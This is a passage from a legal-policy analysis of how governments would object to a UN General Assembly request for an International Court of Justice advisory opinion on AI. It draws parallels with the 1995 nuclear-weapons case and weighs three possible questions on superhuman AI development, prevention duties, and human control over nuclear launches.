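The US position is recent. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and its ambassador said the resolution should complement future UN initiatives (UN News, 2024). That October it joined Britain, France and others in sponsoring the Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). A year later, under a new president, it voted against that resolution's successor. A later president could reverse the policy again, so the prediction holds only while the present policy lasts.

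**Russia** is harder to place, as it was in 1995. It opposed all three military texts, but in late November 2026 it persuaded the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, to approve its draft on AI governance. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and says the full Assembly will take up the text in December. Aleshin (2026) reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* that a Russian diplomat said the states supporting the text wanted to build a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations.

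Russia seems to oppose UN limits on weapons but to welcome a UN role that might weaken American control of civilian AI. It would probably object to a question about autonomous weapons or nuclear command, but it might well support one about civilian development, particularly if the question embarrassed the United States.

Britain and France voted against the text on nuclear command, although in 2022 they had promised, together with the United States, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They apparently accepted the main demand but disliked the Assembly making it. Their position in 1995 was similar: they accepted that humanitarian law limited nuclear weapons but did not want the Court to say what followed from that. They would probably object to any AI question that touched on nuclear weapons.

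A question about development alone would be more awkward for Britain. Druzin and colleagues recall that Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, Britain could hardly tell the judges that the danger is imaginary. Both countries could let the question through and argue for a narrow answer, as they apparently did in the climate case.

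**China** has good reason to object, because a duty to restrain AI development would fall first on the United States and China. But it has also called for more international governance of AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. It has avoided taking sides on autonomous weapons, abstaining on UN resolutions in 2023 (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*), 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024) and 2025. China took no part in the nuclear case, and it could stay out again and leave the United States to argue that the Court should refuse to answer.

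**India** has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It voted against the autonomous weapons text in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed it nor abstained in 2025. These votes all concern weapons and are too little evidence to show what India would do about a question on AI development.

### Who is in the position of the nuclear-armed states

In 1995 the strongest opponents of the request had nuclear weapons, relied on them for their security and would have lost most from a finding of illegality. The United States and China are closest to that position on AI. However, they also have a commercial interest in AI, which no government had in its warheads. Trump told the Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution".

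Countries without the technology are also in a different position than they were over nuclear weapons. By 1995 most states without nuclear weapons had promised in the NPT not to acquire them, so they would have given up nothing if the Court had ruled against the weapons. Many countries without leading AI companies, however, want more AI. In the debate on the Russian draft, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating and using the technology, and Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the UN's discussions. The draft treaty on superintelligence would prevent states that stayed out from getting the chips and factories they might use to build it. A government that fears being shut out may not want the Court to rule that states have a duty to hold AI development back.

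This could shrink the majority for a request, which would need more votes in favour than against. The 118 votes for the text on nuclear command in 2025 may not carry over to a request. The 1994 request to the Court received only 78 votes, far fewer than India's draft treaty on nuclear weapons had. The Russian draft passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes and 42 according to Kommersant. Those figures are close to the 1994 result, with rather more opposition.

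The most likely sponsors are states that have already pushed for rules on weapons. Before the CCW's conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. In December the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). These efforts don't show that the same states would sponsor a question about civilian AI.

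### Companies as developers

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies do much of the work on AI. Druzin and colleagues explain that human rights law binds states but does not yet bind companies directly. The UN's guiding principles for business are not law, and companies decide how far to follow them.

Governments could object that the Assembly would be asking about the conduct of companies rather than their own, an argument nobody had in 1995. The objection is weak if the sponsors word the request carefully. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must protect people from foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private businesses, and that this can mean licensing and supervising a dangerous activity. A request could ask about that duty without mentioning companies' own obligations.

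Companies would matter more as a source of evidence, because they know most about what their systems can do. But only states and international organisations may submit statements to the Court, so the judges might depend on the American government for facts about American systems while that government was asking them to refuse the request. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes more generally that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private firms, and often strongly opposed to it.

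Company leaders may also disagree with their government. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight as Trump denounced it. Xinhua reported that several American industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, and the sponsors of a request could quote those leaders against the US government.

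### The talks that objectors could say an opinion would disturb

In 1995 the objecting states could point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had just extended, and to a nuclear test-ban treaty due within a year. Today's talks on AI are less advanced.

- **Autonomous weapons.** A week of negotiations among the CCW's members ended on 21 November 2026. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, which summarizes a Guardian report,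 adds Britain, France and Germany to those that resisted being bound. The CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.
- **Military AI.** The Netherlands, one of the six objecting states in 1995, introduced the 2025 text that arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Its delegate told the committee, in a United Nations transcript, that the sponsors did not presume "a fixed endpoint".
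- **The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel.** The Assembly set up both in August 2025 and limited them to non-military uses. It scheduled dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments use the dialogue to compare policies, and it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.
- **The United States and China.** After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released afterwards.

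In November 2026 the Security Council held a high-level debate on conflict and rapid technological change, at which Spoljaric spoke, according to the ICRC (2026).

### Arguments governments have already used

Governments have already made several of the 1995 complaints against other UN texts. In 2023 Russia said the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). This resembles the 1995 warning about disarmament talks. Russia's complaint is less convincing because Russia was itself stalling the CCW's conference in November 2026 over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

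EconoTimes reports three more examples from the Second Committee's session in November 2026. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the Russian draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus, much as France, Germany and the United States had cited the divided vote of 1994. On a separate draft about trade, the United States said the Assembly was taking up discussions that belonged elsewhere, such as in the World Trade Organization.

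Diplomats from these governments already make these arguments about the Assembly's role in AI and trade. None was talking about the Court, but they could easily adapt the arguments to it.

### Each objection in its AI form

The table compares how well each objection fitted nuclear weapons in 1995 with how well it would fit AI. The AI versions of the objections are all inferences.

| Objection in 1995 | Likely AI version | Compared with 1995 | Reason |
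|---|---|---|---|
| No actual dispute | No state accuses another of unlawfully developing AI | Unchanged | The question would again be about every state's duties |
| Missing facts | Nobody knows what future systems will do | Stronger for future systems, weaker for those in use | Experts disagree about whether the main danger is real |
| No use to the Assembly | The Assembly has a panel and a dialogue and needs no court | Weaker | It has more AI work for an opinion to guide |
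| Political subject, motives and votes | The sponsors want to slow the leading countries down or share their technology | Unchanged | Governments suspected the sponsors in 1994 too |
| Harm to the Court's standing | The leading AI power would ignore the opinion | Stronger | Its president has already rejected international control |
| Law-making | No rule on AI development exists, so the judges would have to invent one | Stronger for development, unchanged for weapons | The law of armed conflict covers weapons, but nothing as settled covers research |
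| Harm to talks | An opinion would upset the CCW or the US–China dialogue | Weaker for the CCW, unchanged for the dialogue | The CCW's members have agreed on little that an opinion could spoil |

#### Missing facts

The judges in the nuclear case knew what a nuclear explosion does, but not the circumstances in which a state might cause one. With advanced AI, experts disagree about the danger itself. Druzin and colleagues write that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, and cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is enough to worry a government, but objectors would point to the researchers who disagreed. They could also quote the draft treaty on superintelligence, which bans work that would bring it closer because of "uncertainty as to when further progress would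 produce" it.

This objection would be much weaker against a question about systems already in use. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts. Lawyers could examine those cases, whereas in 1995 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years.

#### Law-making

The nuclear-armed states weakened their own objection by accepting that humanitarian law applied to their weapons. They would have less to concede on AI development. Druzin and colleagues base their case on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a grave risk. They point out that a UN human rights committee has considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, and that the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect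 life to a waste site and a reservoir. They extend this reasoning to AI.

Objectors would call that last step legislation. They could cite the article, which says that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours and that no legal framework currently exists for the threat of extinction. It also describes a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding treaty on AI risks, but notes that it does not specifically address that threat. A government could argue, as the United States did about weapons treaties in 1995, that states would have put such a duty in the treaty if they had accepted one.

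On weapons, objectors would probably quote supporters of new rules. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that humanitarian law "does not provide all the answers" on autonomous weapons. But it added in the same sentence that the law already restricts them, and a court could explain those restrictions without inventing any law. States can also ask for a treaty without admitting that no law exists. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful and asked about a treaty against it in the same resolution.

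#### Usefulness

The objectors would have a weaker case here than in 1995. The Assembly's president said in September 2026 that 128 of the 194 delegations in the annual debate had spoken about AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. Speeches do not prove that the Assembly needs legal advice, but the Assembly now has a dialogue on governance that an opinion could inform, which is a more specific reason than any the sponsors gave in 1994.

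Objectors could reply that the panel and the dialogue already give the Assembly what it needs. But a scientific panel can assess what AI does, not what the law requires. Mexico voted for the Russian draft while asking governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given both bodies, which suggests a more careful version of the argument. A state that wanted to delay a request could ask the Assembly to let both bodies finish their work first.

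#### Harm to talks and to the Court

Objectors would struggle to claim that an opinion would wreck the CCW's work. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message to the conference in November, urged its members towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They settled for two more years of discussion. The physicist Max Tegmark complained to the Associated Press that this would be the fourteenth year of talking. Objectors could say that an opinion would harden positions before 2028, but the governments that most resisted binding rules are among those most likely to say so.

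The US–China dialogue is a better example for the objecting states. It is new, only two governments are involved, and either can end it. If the Court said that states must restrain dangerous AI development, each government could accuse the other of breaking the law and refuse to discuss anything else. An opinion could also give the two governments agreed terms to start from. Neither forecast has more evidence than the other, and the predictions made in 1995 had the same problem.

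The warning that an opinion could damage the Court's standing is more realistic now, because the United States would probably dismiss an opinion that it must regulate its AI companies. In 1995 it at least accepted that the Assembly could ask a legal question about nuclear weapons. But if the judges refused a request for this reason, any powerful government could block one by announcing in advance that it would ignore the answer.

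## How the Court's 1996 reasons would apply to three possible AI questions

The strength of the objections to a request about AI would depend on what the Assembly asked. The three questions in the table are illustrations, and no government has proposed any of them.

| Short name | Draft question | Model | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban question | Is the development of AI that surpasses humans at virtually all tasks in any circumstance permitted under international law? | The 1994 nuclear request | No general ban, and no firm view on whether every such project would be lawful |
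| Prevention question | What must states do under international law to prevent serious cross-border harm from AI developed on their territory? | The 2023 climate request | A set of general duties, mostly to regulate and to assess risks |
| Nuclear control question | Does humanitarian law require human control over a decision to use nuclear weapons? | None | Existing law applies, but probably no clear yes |

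The Court's 1996 reasons suggest four tests for each question: whether it is legal, whether judges can answer it without speculating about facts, whether the Assembly could use the answer, and whether existing rules are enough for the judges to answer without making new law.

### Whether anyone may develop superhuman AI

The ban question is a legal one because it asks whether certain conduct is compatible with international law. Its wording would cause difficulty because nobody has agreed on what "virtually all tasks" covers, or on whether development begins when a company buys chips, trains a model or tests it. But the Court repeated in its 2025 climate opinion that unclear drafting does not deprive it of jurisdiction and that it can interpret a question where necessary.

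An AI question that copied the 1994 wording would also shift the subject from use to development. The Assembly asked in 1994 about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and developing a powerful AI system is more like building a bomb than dropping one. The Assembly warned of "the continuing existence and development of nuclear weapons" in the preamble to its request, but it did not ask whether developing them was lawful. The International Court of Justice came near that issue only because some states argued that merely possessing the weapons was an unlawful threat. The Court replied that whether possession was an unlawful threat depended on what use of force the owner had in mind. Some governments also reminded the Court of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, where it had said that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted.

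The judges could find out whether a ban exists by reading treaties and studying what states do. If there were no ban, they would need to know how the project was run. One government might build the system in a sealed laboratory, test it at every stage and be ready to stop, while another might let a company train one without supervision. The words "in any circumstance" cover both, and a judge who was sure the unsupervised project was unlawful would still not know whether the careful one was.

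In 1996 the Court could describe what every nuclear weapon does, writing that the destructive power of these weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". It declined to estimate the risk that a nuclear exchange would escalate, because it thought it enough to tell states to bear the weapons' nature and risks in mind. Superhuman AI has no agreed description that would let judges skip such an estimate. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks that scientists accept as possible but cannot estimate, and risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they put human extinction from AI in the last group.

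A government that wanted the Court to refuse an AI question could argue that the question was too speculative, much as American and British lawyers did about nuclear scenarios in 1995. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made a similar complaint when California considered a safety bill for advanced AI, saying that developers would have to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

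The objection that an opinion would not be useful would fail, since the Court leaves that judgment to the Assembly. But the sponsors would have a weaker case than in 1994, when the Assembly had repeatedly declared against nuclear weapons and the Court could test those declarations. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted by consensus, had nearly the opposite aim. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, it was meant "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and left out military AI. An opinion could still help governments considering a treaty against superhuman AI, because they would learn whether existing law already banned it or they had to create the ban themselves.

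The same objections would almost certainly be raised over AI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice looked for a rule prohibiting nuclear weapons rather than one authorising them. It found no general ban, but it saw the treaties on acquiring, deploying and testing these weapons as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition".

A judge who looked for a similar trend in AI would find little. Sancin's *Selected Aspects of Intersections Among Artificial Intelligence* lists a Council of Europe convention, the European Union's AI Act and non-binding recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO. The AI Act bans some systems as an unacceptable risk, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not directly address the danger of extinction. The judge would not find a customary ban either. The Court found none on nuclear weapons, even though opponents could cite fifty years in which nobody had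 used one, and states have no comparable record of holding back from AI.

The last issue is the right to life. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the "arbitrary" taking of life. The UN committee that monitors the treaty treats a killing as arbitrary if it has no basis in law, if it is out of proportion to its aim, or if less harmful means would have worked. Druzin and colleagues argue that no aim could justify losing control of a system that went on to cause human extinction. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to the catastrophe itself. To rule against a project that might lead to one, judges would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was.

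The right to life can also count in favour of AI. The same article cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life. A court would probably hesitate to interpret this right as imposing a ban in all circumstances.

The Court would probably give an incomplete answer. It would probably find, by a large majority, that there is no general ban. It would add that states' other duties still applied, and that it could not say in advance whether every project would comply. The sponsors would probably gain less than they did in 1996, because no AI treaty contains an article like the NPT's on disarmament, from which the Court drew a duty to negotiate. Governments that wanted to build the technology could then quote the opinion as permission, much as Guillaume inferred permission from the Court's silence about extreme self-defence.

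### What states must do to prevent harm abroad

The prevention question would be easier to establish as a legal one. In the climate case, the Court needed only one paragraph to find that questions about states' obligations were legal. Objectors could say that this draft question assumes a duty nobody has established, but the judges could begin by asking whether that duty exists.

They would start with the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which goes back to the Trail Smelter case over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators decided that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the Court held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

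A state meets the duty by acting with due diligence, which means taking the care that the risk and its own resources call for. The climate opinion in the United Nations text explains what this involves:

- The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if nobody has yet suffered any.
- The size of the risk depends on both its probability and its severity.
- A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it has not broken the law merely because it failed.
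- It needs laws that cover private operators as well as public ones, and it has to enforce them.
- It must look for scientific information, assess risky activities and sometimes warn and consult other states.
- States with more money and expertise have to do more, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves.

#### A standard made for uncertainty

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that could help criminals shut down hospitals in other countries. The judges could say that the company's government must have rules on testing, read the results and warn the countries at risk, without having to imagine the attack. This deals with the missing facts better than paragraph 15 of the nuclear opinion did, because a government can have these duties before anyone knows whether the harm will happen.

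Disagreement among experts would still matter, since it affects how much care the law demands. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", relying on the fact that the risk was "indisputably established". It could not describe the risk of extinction from AI that way. The Assembly's scientific panel on AI dates only from 2025, while governments have been approving climate reports since 1990.

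But a government could not use the disagreement as an excuse. The Court adopted a ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails to act with due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Governments have supplied some of these indications themselves. Druzin and colleagues quote China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". A government that has said this could hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate the danger. The ruling might only require it to investigate and take modest precautions, though, rather than stop the work.

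#### What the Assembly could do with the answer

The Assembly could use a list of duties in its dialogue on AI governance, where governments have no agreed minimum standard for their policies. In September 2025, officials and company representatives called for more international scrutiny at meetings of the Assembly and the Security Council (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). An opinion would clarify how much of that scrutiny states already owe each other.

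The climate opinion is some evidence that general answers get used. A year later, Papadaki (2026) wrote that the opinion provides "legal scaffolding" for interpreting and developing the law on climate change. One of her examples is its effect on how the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, framed two new topics.

#### Whether the duty reaches AI at all

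The sponsors' main difficulty would be the word "environment". In the climate opinion, the Court described the duty as preventing significant harm to the environment and had no reason to say whether it went further. Shutting down a hospital's computers, for example, does not harm the environment in any ordinary sense.

The Court did extend the duty to greenhouse gases in 2025. Some governments had argued that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another, like the smelter's fumes, and not a global process such as climate change. The judges rejected this by quoting the Court's 1996 nuclear opinion, which had recognised a general obligation to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. That passage would not extend the duty to AI, because it is also about the environment.

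The judges could avoid the problem by returning to the 1949 judgment. That case was about mines and warships, which shows that the underlying principle covers more than pollution. But it concerned a state that knowingly allowed the harm, and a government that doubted the danger of AI would deny that it knew of any.

They could also rely on the duty to protect life, which Druzin and colleagues extend to dangers from AI, including across borders. The Court's climate opinion quoted the UN committee's view that this duty covers environmental harm by private actors. But human rights treaties mainly protect people under a state's own jurisdiction, so this argument is stronger for a government's duties to its own population than for its duties to people abroad.

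Druzin and colleagues also rely on the precautionary principle, and they report the opposition to it fairly. They note that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety apply it beyond the environment. But the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law it still applies only to the environment, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law. The Court could avoid most of this argument, because in 2025 it treated precaution as part of due diligence. If due diligence applies to AI, some precaution probably applies too.

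A prudent court would go no further than existing law. In the climate case, the Court recalled that judges may not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". It also refused to apply the principle that polluters should pay for their pollution, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states had not accepted that it applies directly between them. In an opinion on AI, the Court would probably say that governments must supervise risky development on their territory by companies and others, assess serious dangers and share what they learn. It would not limit how capable a system may be or order a pause.

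The law-making objection is stronger here than it was in the climate case, because the Paris Agreement gave the judges detailed commitments to interpret and there is no comparable treaty on AI. But the Court said that non-binding norms can help to define due diligence, so the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI would give the judges some guidance. I expect almost all the judges would agree to answer, and some would object if the majority extended the duty far beyond the environment.

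### Whether a human must decide on a nuclear strike

The nuclear control question looks the safest, because it is limited to one branch of law and one kind of decision. France could not repeat its complaint that the request left out the rule and the branch of law. Nuclear-armed governments would probably say that launch procedures belong to defence policy. In 1996 the Court discussed the law without ruling on the policy of deterrence, and it could do so again.

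The Assembly would also have an obvious use for the answer. It has already called for human control over nuclear command systems, and it would learn whether a government that refused was breaking the law or only declining to follow a recommendation.

How many facts the judges needed would depend on how they interpreted the law. A president might order a strike after reading an AI system's report of incoming missiles, or a system might launch by itself when its sensors detected an attack. If humanitarian law requires a person to make the decision, the automatic system is unlawful however well it works. If legality depends only on what happens to civilians, the judges would have to ask whether a machine might choose targets more carefully than a frightened official with ten minutes to decide. They would then need evidence about equipment that governments keep secret, and some of that equipment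 does not exist yet.

The rules can be read as requiring human control over attacks or as allowing automatic systems. The International Court of Justice wrote in 1996 that states must never use weapons that are "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". An automatic system that could not tell them apart would break this rule, but so would a human commander who fired the same weapon at random. Supporters of human control could argue that an attacker has to weigh civilian losses against military advantage, and that only a person can make that judgment and answer for it at a trial. Their opponents would reply that the rule requires a proportionate attack but does not specify who must make the judgment.

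The sponsors would probably also cite the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 1996 the Court called it an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but used it to confirm that existing rules apply to nuclear weapons, not to create a new one. The right to life would add little, because the Court held that in war the law of armed conflict decides whether a killing is arbitrary.

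A customary rule would be hard to prove. In 1996 the Court accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of custom, but found those on nuclear weapons insufficient, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Many states also abstained on the 2025 text on nuclear command. The promise by Britain, France and the United States to keep humans in control is better evidence of what those states do, but it doesn't show that they think the law requires human control.

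In 1996 the Court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence. If it now explained how a government should decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, readers might conclude that it thought some strikes were lawful. States that want to abolish nuclear weapons might therefore prefer not to request an opinion, though they would otherwise be natural sponsors.

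The Court would probably say that humanitarian law applies to any launch system, that states are responsible for what their systems do, and that some automatic systems would be unlawful. It would be less likely to hold that a human must always decide. If it said that no specific rule requires human control, it could weaken the promises governments have already made. The sponsors could reduce that risk by asking what humanitarian law requires of a state that uses AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, because the judges could then set out the duties without having to answer yes or no.

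### Replies to the critics

The objections are weakest against the prevention question. It concerns duties that already exist, so the Court could answer it completely in general terms, but a general answer to the ban question would omit what governments most wanted to know. Judging by its record since 1996, the Court would probably agree to answer any of the three questions, though judges would be most likely to vote against answering the ban question.

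Critics could fairly say that the prevention question survives because its answer would be too general to matter. Governments would all agree to be diligent and then disagree about what that meant. Papadaki recognises a similar danger, and describes the Court in the climate case as steering between false hopes and theoretical analysis. Still, some of the duties are specific enough to check. Anyone can find out whether a country has a law on testing dangerous systems, and whether its officials told other governments about a serious risk.

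If the Court tried to be more specific, critics would object that it lacked the evidence, as Buergenthal did in the wall case. This objection is strong against any finding about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but much weaker against a finding that states must investigate the possibility, since a lack of evidence is a reason to investigate.

Other critics would put off regulating AI until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues quote one of them, the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts AI's certain benefits with its uncertain dangers. Opponents of regulation often cite Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Due diligence also depends on cost and a state's resources, so it would not oblige governments to give up AI's benefits to avoid every risk,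 however small.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the Court is the wrong place to develop this law. A human rights court could hear a real complaint, with evidence from both sides. Druzin and colleagues themselves recommend litigation of that kind, though they think it might be difficult to find a tribunal with jurisdiction to test the wider duty of precaution against AI. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has accepted the jurisdiction of an international court that hears individual human rights complaints. An advisory request would not need either country's consent, because the Court's answer would not be binding.
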